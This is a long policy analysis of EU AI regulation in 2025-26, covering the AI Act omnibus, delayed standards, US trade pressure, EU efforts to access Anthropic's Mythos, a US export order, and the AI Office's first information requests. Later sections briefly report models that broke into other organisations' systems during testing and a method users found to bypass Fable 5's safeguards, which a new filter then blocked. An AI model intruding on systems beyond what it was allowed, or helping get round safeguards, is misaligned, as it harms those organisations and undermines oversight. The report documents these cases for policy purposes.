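Another reply is that the right comparison for many countries is no AI law at all. A product-safety law that misses some harms to rights would give their citizens more protection than they have now, unless it took the place of a better law. But the AI Act works alongside the GDPR and the EU's laws against discrimination, so people in a country that copied it without having similar laws would get much less protection than Europeans do.

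The objection is weaker for frontier models, because product-safety methods are better suited to their main dangers, such as help with building weapons. Under the Code, which also covers large-scale manipulation, developers should consider risks to fundamental rights. The American state laws leave out both risks, so a developer that follows only those laws does not have to test for them.

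## Why the EU postponed its own rules: competitiveness fears and American pressure

Slow adoption could reduce the EU's influence even if no company leaves its market, because a government that fears falling behind may loosen its own rules. The EU loosened some of its rules in 2026 through the AI omnibus. Officials mostly blamed late technical standards, but their documents show that they also strongly wanted to make European companies more competitive. The American government was attacking EU digital rules at the same time, but mostly targeted other laws.

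### From the Draghi report to the omnibus

The omnibus grew out of *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report on the whole European economy that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote at von der Leyen's request. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, according to Tech Policy Press' *Draghi's European competitiveness report key findings*. He objected to laws that dictate business practices in advance to prevent possible risks. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

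EU leaders responded in November 2024 with a declaration that called for "launching a simplification revolution". The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* traces the omnibus to that declaration and to the reports by Draghi and Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. The Commission has since proposed ten omnibus packages on subjects including AI, farming, chemicals, defence and cars.

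In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act, according to Euronews. That September, in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) supported a narrower pause, on the high-risk rules, "until we better understand the drawbacks". By then he was less worried about the rules on models. He said the first bans had caused no major complications and the Code of Practice had helped clarify what developers must do. He also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks.

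The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. The table shows how Parliament and the Council changed it. Its main sources are *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | 6 or 12 months after standards or other support tools are ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 | Those final deadlines, whether or not the standards are ready |
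| Training staff to understand AI | Companies' duty replaced by one on governments to promote it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Public registration of systems that the provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules | Dropped | Kept, with less information |
| AI in machinery | No exemption | Moved to the EU's machinery law, which must add equivalent safety requirements |
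| Medium-sized companies | Some of the relief that small companies get | Same, with minor changes |
| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Nothing | Two new bans |
| Duties on general-purpose models | Kept | Kept |

The postponement will have some permanent effects. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the rules start, it can generally keep selling that type of system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in early 2027 would have had to meet the rules immediately under the original schedule, but under the omnibus it may not have to meet them for years.

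Little changed for frontier developers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) stressed that the omnibus neither suspended the Act nor removed its rules on general-purpose models. But the Commission lost the power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act, which could have given the Code general validity across the EU. It can still assess a code as adequate, and developers can still rely on one to show compliance.

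The AI Office gained power by taking over the supervision of many AI systems from national authorities. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, and that the Commission could fill 15 of those posts by moving existing employees. This expansion suggests that the EU was not trying to dismantle its AI rules.

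### Late technical standards

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them accurate, robust and secure, but gives no tests or numbers. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the technical details. Their joint committee on AI drafts each standard, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it in the Enquiry stage. A second ballot, the Formal Vote, normally follows. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

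Once the Commission has listed a standard, a company that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Without a listed standard, the company has to devise its own tests and persuade an assessor that they are good enough.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the Act, and wanted them by April 2025. That month the standards bodies said the work would probably run into 2026, according to *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). A later CEN-CENELEC presentation gives a new deadline of August 2026, when the high-risk rules were due to start, and projects delivery in the second half of that year. The Commission would then need more time to check the standards.

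In October 2025 the standards bodies tried to catch up by skipping the Formal Vote for any draft that passed its Enquiry. Comments from the Enquiry would have to wait for the standard's next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. In June 2026, less than two months before the high-risk rules were due to apply, the bodies approved the first standard for the Act, on quality management (CEN-CENELEC, *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*).

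Late standards were a real reason for the delay, but not the only one. Companies may comply without a standard, and the Act lets the Commission write its own technical specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver, so the rules could have started on time at a higher cost. Late standards also do not explain the lighter duty to train staff or the relief for medium-sized companies. Parliament and the Council removed the one mechanism that would have tied the start of the rules to the standards because they wanted to give companies a predictable date. The rules could therefore still start before the standards are ready.

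The delay in the standards helps explain why the EU postponed one part of the Act but not another. Developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice, so they did not need to wait for standards from CEN and CENELEC.

Meanwhile, other frameworks were available. The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023, and companies can already get certified under it. The American NIST framework came out earlier the same year. A company that has built its procedures around either one has reason to want European standards that resemble it. A government writing its own law can refer to a finished text instead of waiting for Europe's standards.

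Neither framework is a substitute for the Act's own standards. Buscemi and colleagues note that NIST's is voluntary guidance for managing risk inside one organisation, whereas the Act starts from binding obligations. There is little sign yet that companies have switched, since those in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's count cited the AI Act far more often than either framework.

### Fear of falling behind

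Concern about competitiveness explains the parts of the omnibus unrelated to standards. In his 2025 speech, Draghi connected uncertainty over the Act with low AI use among small firms and Europe's small output of large models. The Commission's proposal opens with a promise to strengthen competitiveness and lighten regulatory burdens before turning to the missing standards and national authorities.

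The two members of the European Parliament who led the negotiations gave different reasons for the omnibus. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so they could build their companies in Europe and stay there. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the omnibus was about legal certainty and had preserved the Act's structure. Both statements appear in the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

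The votes suggest that many MEPs wanted to loosen the Act further. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records 569 votes in favour of its negotiating position in March 2026, 45 against and 23 abstentions. In June the final text passed by 423 to 57, and abstentions rose to 174.

The European Conservatives and Reformists said before the vote that they would abstain because the omnibus did not simplify the rules enough, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The liberals and two groups further to the right also wanted more simplification. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail". Pisonero Hernández does not say whose blackmail they meant.

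A desire to protect European companies would also explain the pattern in the table. Europe has many manufacturers, banks and employers that build or use high-risk systems but very few frontier developers, so the rules the EU eased are the ones that bind European companies most.

### American pressure

Besides the AI Act, Washington complained about European taxes on digital services, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how platforms handle illegal and harmful content.

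| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warns at a Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry |
| 21 February 2025 | President Trump signs a memorandum threatening tariffs over foreign digital taxes and fines, and tells trade officials to consider reopening investigations into those taxes |
| April 2025 | The US mission to the EU writes to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice |
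| 25 August 2025 | Trump threatens extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considers discriminatory |
| 5 September 2025 | Trump threatens a trade investigation after the Commission fines Google |
| 24 November 2025 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick links lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules |
| 16 December 2025 | The US Trade Representative threatens fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming SAP, Spotify and Mistral among others |
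| 23 December 2025 | The State Department bars Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who championed the DSA, and four anti-disinformation and anti-hate campaigners from entering the United States |

The EU had reason to take the threats seriously. Draghi said that European reliance on American defence was one of the reasons given for accepting a 2025 trade deal "largely on American terms". Despite the size of the EU's market, the Commission may hesitate to fine American companies because member states need American weapons.

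But the timing suggests that Washington did not cause the omnibus. Draghi's report came out before Trump won the 2024 election, and EU leaders called for simplification more than two months before he took office. Lutnick made his demand five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, so the proposal evidently had not satisfied him.

American pressure explains the content of the omnibus even less well. The duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers, and the American government had formally objected to the Code that spells them out. The EU still published the Code and left those duties unchanged in the omnibus. It also added a ban on sexual deepfakes, which Pisonero Hernández links to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by the American company xAI.

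American companies also lobbied over the rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, wanted fixed start dates for the high-risk rules and named the two that became law. Niestadt also reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". However, the two dates were the Commission's own final deadlines, and European industry had asked for a delay too. Lobbying probably helped bring about the delay, but the American influence is hard to separate from the European.

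### Fines despite the threats

The Commission kept fining American companies during the dispute. In April 2025 it fined Apple EUR 500 million and Meta EUR 200 million, the first penalties under the DMA, which the White House called "economic extortion". In September it fined Google EUR 2.95 billion under ordinary competition law for favouring its own advertising services, and in December it fined X EUR 120 million under the DSA. It fined Google again in 2026, this time under the DMA.

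American threats did not stop enforcement in these cases, but they may have affected its timing and severity. The Commission reportedly held back the September fine on Google for several days after the EU's trade commissioner raised concerns about tariff talks. The DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and Apple's was less than 0.2%. There could be ordinary legal reasons for that, since the law was new and its requirements were disputed. An order to change a product can also cost a company far more than a small fine.

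The fines are also an imperfect guide to how the AI Act would be enforced. The DMA and DSA cases concerned services with huge European audiences and drew on years of evidence about their conduct. A dispute over whether a developer tested a new model well enough would depend on technical judgments that the company could contest more easily.

### Credibility or a workable law

Critics of the omnibus expect it to damage the EU's standing as a rule-maker. *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Armangau, 2025) reports that, on the day of the proposal, experts and MEPs regretted the retreat from rules only a year old. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 spent money that their slower competitors could save, which gives every company a reason to wait before the next deadline. Foreign lawmakers who want to see such a law in practice will have to look to South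 Korea instead, where rules on high-impact systems have applied since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's equivalent.

The Commission also drew complaints for skipping a full impact assessment on the grounds that the changes were technical. The European consumer organisation BEUC replied that the changes went far beyond targeted modifications, and Niestadt notes that EU guidelines normally require an assessment when the Commission has a choice between policies. Other governments may notice this haste, since the EU presents itself as a model of careful lawmaking.

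Defenders of the delay answer that a law nobody can apply is a poor model. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the extension reasonable. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) that removing the deadline would let legislators assess whether the Act works in practice. A government that copied the high-risk rules in 2026 would have adopted duties without the standards that explain how to meet them. If the standards are finished by December 2027, a government could copy them along with the rules.

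This defence is persuasive for a single delay tied to a specific problem. It will be much weaker if the EU postpones the rules again or uses the extra time to cut them, as DIGITALEUROPE's title suggests it hopes. The damage to safety norms is limited so far, because frontier developers' duties stayed the same. But those developers learned that the EU will change an AI deadline six days before it falls if enough companies ask.

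### Bradford on regulation and innovation

The political case for the omnibus is based on the assumption that strict rules are an important cause of Europe's technology gap. Bradford disputes this in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). She attributes the gap mainly to a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws combined with a fear of failure, and a weaker record of attracting foreign talent.

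Google, Amazon and Facebook dominated their markets well before the GDPR applied, and founders moved to the United States mostly for customers and capital. Both facts support Bradford's argument. The relative fall in European venture investment after the GDPR is a partial counterargument, but regulation can worsen a gap it did not create, and Bradford's argument allows for that.

Draghi agrees with much of Bradford's diagnosis. His 2025 speech asked for a single set of company rules across the EU, more money for growing firms and cheaper energy. He said European gas cost nearly four times as much as American gas, and industrial electricity more than twice as much. But he blames regulation more than she does, and he particularly wanted a "radical simplification" of the GDPR.

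The omnibus will probably do little for growth, judging by the Commission's own figures. Niestadt puts the expected savings at no more than EUR 429.5 million a year, or less than one euro per EU inhabitant. Just over half was to come from dropping the duty to train staff, which legislators then partly restored. Postponing the high-risk rules accounts for at most EUR 204 million. These estimates cover only administrative costs. The Commission did not estimate the value of any products that companies would have abandoned because of the rules.

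If Bradford is right, the gap will remain after the omnibus, and so will the political pressure to loosen the rules. The Commission is already reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws, and the public consultation for that review closed in March 2026. The omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, but the review could reopen debate about them.

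## Who controlled access to frontier models in 2026? Mythos and the US export order

The omnibus left the EU's duties on frontier models in place, but in the spring of 2026 those duties did not help the Commission examine Claude Mythos, the model that worried European governments most. Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic decided who could use it. In June the American government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days.

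### Five months of talks over Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it off general sale because it thought a wide release could lead to large-scale cyberattacks. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to the model to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and to 40 other unnamed organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Anthropic wanted these companies and organisations to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them.

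Britain also had early access. Its AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* about a week after Anthropic's announcement. The institute reported a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated multi-step attacks, but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

EU countries were much further behind. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was already in contact with Anthropic over the Code of Practice, but LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed to MEPs on 6 May that their discussions had not led to access.

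OpenAI saw an opportunity, and George Osborne, a former British finance minister who was leading the company's talks with the Commission, wrote that month to offer access to its own new model for finding software flaws. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. Meanwhile, Britain's institute tested a newer version of Mythos, which The Decoder reported was the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated attacks.

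The Commission and Anthropic met four or five times, and in late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could join Project Glasswing. Bloomberg broke the news on 1 June in *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, a source told Agence Europe (*Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*).

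On 1 July the Commission confirmed that this offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some reports, however, treated the offer as access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the organisations that lost access in June, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, wrote on 7 July that ENISA had gained it.

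On 10 September a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA had received a later version, Mythos 5, and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* explains that ENISA may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA therefore appears never to have used Mythos Preview. There is no public sign that the AI Office has used any version, even though it, and not ENISA, has the legal power to enforce the rules on frontier models against Anthropic.

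### Why Britain had access without a binding law

The AI Act gave the AI Office little power over Anthropic in April. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties on general-purpose models, and Anthropic had not put Mythos on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Mythos was not on its market.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company's internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU or affects the rights of people there. But technology companies dispute whether the rules apply at all before launch, according to Bertuzzi. The AI Office therefore has a weaker claim to examine models that companies hold back as too dangerous to sell than models they sell to everyone.

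Since August, the Commission has been able to request access to a systemic-risk model to evaluate it. It said in May that it would use its new powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. The Next Web therefore went too far when it wrote in June that the Act had no mechanism to compel an American company to share its most powerful model.

The British institute has probably benefited from having no regulatory powers. Bertuzzi says this is why OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to have their models evaluated there. If British testers find a serious flaw, the developer gets useful advice, whereas it may face an investigation and a fine if the AI Office finds the same flaw. The disadvantage for Britain is that a developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes.

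The British institute also had more expertise to offer than the AI Office. The Decoder reports that the institute has £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that it had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, including a safety unit, but in autumn 2025 it had important leadership posts to fill. Its pay scales are rigid, whereas the British institute can pay more than standard government rates. The AI Office also takes so long to hire that candidates accept other jobs.

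Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because ENISA got access to the two companies' models at very different speeds. It had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, but waited more than three months for Mythos after Anthropic agreed in principle to share it. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the Mythos agreement. Thirty MEPs had called for access, and the AI Act's enforcement powers had begun in August. The American export order also interrupted the talks with Anthropic, so the companies' attitudes do not fully explain the difference.

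Market size explains very little about the dispute. Britain is a smaller market than the EU but got access first. Anthropic was also restricting the model everywhere, so the Commission could not gain much by pointing to the customers Anthropic might win in Europe. Slow adoption therefore probably made no difference. Europe's shortage of frontier laboratories, and of experts who have worked in them, may have mattered more.

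### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products based on one new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either product. The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks.

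The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a specific frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

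Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web reported the European and British approaches to Washington.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| By 25 June | The Commission holds talks with the White House about access; Britain asks for an exemption and hears that there is "zero chance" |
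| 26 June | The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations |
| 30 June | The US government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide; Mythos 5 remains limited to approved American organisations |

British researchers had been among the first people outside Anthropic to test Mythos, and they had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Britain still received no exemption from the US export order. Good relations with a developer can get a government early access, but the developer's own government can order it to end that access.

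There is no evidence that the Commission's talks with the White House helped to end the ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the reported method of bypassing the safeguards. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for their research.

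The new filter applies to users everywhere and blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. So within 18 days, an American order changed a frontier model's safeguards for Europeans as well as Americans, and Anthropic had not planned the change. This is much clearer evidence of a government influencing a developer's worldwide practice than anything in the safety frameworks published after the EU's Code of Practice. It is unclear whether the change made anyone safer, because Anthropic found that several weaker models could do everything the reported method had got Fable 5 to do.

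### Power over a market and power over supply

The EU's regulatory leverage comes from its power over a market. *Supply-side power* is a government's ability to decide who may receive a technology because that government's law applies to the company that makes it or to the staff and computers it depends on.

The Commission can fine Anthropic or make it withdraw a model from the EU, but it cannot make the company sell one there. The American government can stop Anthropic from selling to Europeans, whatever EU law says, and it did so in June even though Anthropic wanted to sell there.

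When the two powers conflict, supply-side power wins at first, because market rules only matter if there is a product to sell. But using it also hurts the country that holds it. Because of the June order, Anthropic lost its American users of both products too, and more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift it. According to the security executive Alex Stamos, cited in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, companies in the United States rushed to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download). If customers expect more bans, they will look for other suppliers, and withholding American models will have less effect. The EU keeps its market when it enforces its rules, unless companies leave.

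Europe has some power over the supply of chips, though not over frontier models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* points out that countries including Germany and the Netherlands play crucial roles in making advanced chips and the machines that produce them, and argues that no credible system of export controls on frontier AI could work without such countries. This gives European governments bargaining power, but restricting chip equipment would be a slow response to suddenly losing access to a model.

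Slow adoption of American models by European banks and hospitals gives the EU's market rules less weight with developers, but it also limits the damage a sudden American ban would do to Europe.

### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed a much milder order on AI. An earlier draft of it would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, makes review voluntary and rules out using the order to create a licensing requirement.

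Under this system, the director of the US National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to be "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. A European agency that wants early access may therefore have to convince American officials as well as the developer.

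On 5 May, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert.

In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to the detailed framework at the White House, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites people familiar with the process who say the framework leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. It would also reportedly limit how a company's staff can use a model during the review. If so, the framework covers a company's internal use of a powerful model before it goes on sale, which the AI Act mostly doesn't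 regulate.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable AI rules, objected to the secrecy, arguing that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models the government had reviewed. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The export order partly supports his complaint, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer for review now knows that the government can cut off its foreign customers.

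The secrecy also makes the framework hard for other governments to copy. Reports under the EU's Code of Practice are mostly confidential too, but anyone can read what the Code requires.

### Queuing for access or building an alternative

The Brussels think tank CEPS saw the Mythos talks as proof of the EU's weakness. In *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), it argued that if the EU has to ask permission to see a threat to its own infrastructure, it is "queuing for" the AI industry rather than shaping it, and that the United States can cut off access overnight. CEPS thought most of the necessary law already existed, but it wanted the AI Office to be able to run its own tests of models' hacking ability, and new duties for websites that offer open models for download.

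In-house testing would make the AI Office less dependent on what developers tell it, but the office would still need access to the models. Duties on download sites would not have helped with Mythos, which nobody could download. CEPS proposed these duties because it expected open models to catch up soon. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra quickly, which shows that the wait for access was shorter for some models than for others.

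Several politicians concluded instead that the United States was an unreliable supplier. The French MEP Christophe Grudler said it held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies, and his Dutch colleague Bart Groothuis called for European models. The German Marshall Fund also thought the ban had strengthened the case for European capacity, but considered full independence neither achievable nor practical. It expected Europe to move national security data to its own systems while businesses kept using American ones, and proposed a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access.

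European customers cannot protect themselves from US restrictions just by choosing a company on better terms with Washington. After the order affecting Anthropic, the government also imposed and then withdrew restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (The Record, *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*). The order alone would be weaker evidence, because it may have been about Anthropic in particular. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

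The Commission estimates that building frontier AI capacity in the EU would cost hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors. The examples of public funding in The Record total EUR 300 million, while Meta alone expected to invest more than $100 billion in 2026. European models would also need computing that foreign governments could not cut off, but American companies dominate Europe's cloud market.

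Some European plans predated the ban. BNP Paribas and Mistral had begun developing an alternative to Mythos during the spring talks. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission proposed new laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping tech sovereignty plan amid fears of foreign dependence* describes them as part of a sovereignty package. France, however, cited the loss of Anthropic's models when it announced that it would replace the American data-analysis company Palantir with a domestic supplier. Germany's domestic intelligence service made a similar change. These decisions reduce dependence on American software but give neither country a frontier model.

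The European Commission published its main response, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 7 July. In it, the Commission complained that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine who can use frontier models. It promised a Blueprint by the end of 2026, with criteria for giving European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities and a plan for what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws one. The Commission also said it would consider buying access jointly with member states.

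The Blueprint will be guidance, so no developer will have to follow it, and a contingency plan cannot restore access to a model the United States has blocked. The Commission's plans for testing may make more difference. It wants to support an EU centre for evaluating frontier models in 2027, which would give developers a European option when they need an outside evaluator under the Code of Practice. For now, most leading evaluators are outside the EU, and the AI Office is to join an international evaluation network coordinated by Britain's AI Security Institute.

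## The first enforcement of the AI Act and the voluntary alternatives, August to December 2026

On 2 August 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for Mythos, the AI Office gained the power to demand information about general-purpose models and access to them. It first used that power three weeks later, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. By early December the Commission had sent several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal case, and lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents. Meanwhile, both companies gave outside evaluators access on terms the companies set, and an American regulator began its own inquiry.

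### The AI Office's powers, step by step

The AI Office normally starts by asking for information. It can request the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If a developer ignores the first request, the Commission can send a second and then fine the developer for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

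If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including as much access as the developer's own employees have. The Office can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

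Under the EU AI Act's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can then tell a developer to meet its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The developer can offer commitments instead. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and take no further action, much as it can in competition cases.

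Fines come last and require formal proceedings. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years.

The Commission can use its other powers without opening proceedings. In an urgent case, it can provisionally keep a model off the EU market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This power is the EU's closest equivalent to the American export order of June, but it would apply only in the EU and only after an apparent breach.

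### Staff and testing capacity

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. On 31 July the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

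The AI Office's 38 new posts may not add much capacity to test frontier models. The AI omnibus gave the Office new tasks, and the Commission had earlier estimated that these would also require 38 new posts. If these are the same posts, many of the new staff will supervise finished systems such as chatbots.

Britain's AI Security Institute, with more than 100 technical staff, had tested at least 16 models by the spring of 2026. There is no public sign that the AI Office has evaluated a frontier model, though it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

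Unlike the British institute, the AI Office can demand a developer's own test results and punish misleading answers, so it does not have to repeat every test. It still needs enough experts to recognise a poor answer. In an open letter to EU leaders, Pour Demain and other campaigners pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including test results and the amount of computing used (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises the letter).

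Outside experts could fill some of the gap, but Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. The Commission must also consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. This protects against conflicts of interest, but it may count against some of the most experienced candidates, because evaluators usually learn to test frontier models by working with the companies that build them.

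### Requests to more than 30 companies

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, thought the requests were harder to answer than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. The AI Office asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about their duties on evaluation, security and incident reporting.

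Reports differ on how many companies had to answer questions about safety. A Commission spokesman said more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Euractiv, which interviewed Virkkunen, reports that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, and says only that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security. Both reports could be right if the Commission sent one large batch of requests and asked a smaller group extra questions, as Mätzler's account suggests. The Commission has not named the companies or said how large the smaller group was.

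Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had left out some providers because it had been in close contact with them for months. The lack of a request therefore did not necessarily mean that the Commission trusted a company less or had overlooked it.

In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, and whether they run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. The Code of Practice deals with all of these subjects, so the requests were partly a check on whether its signatories were keeping their promises.

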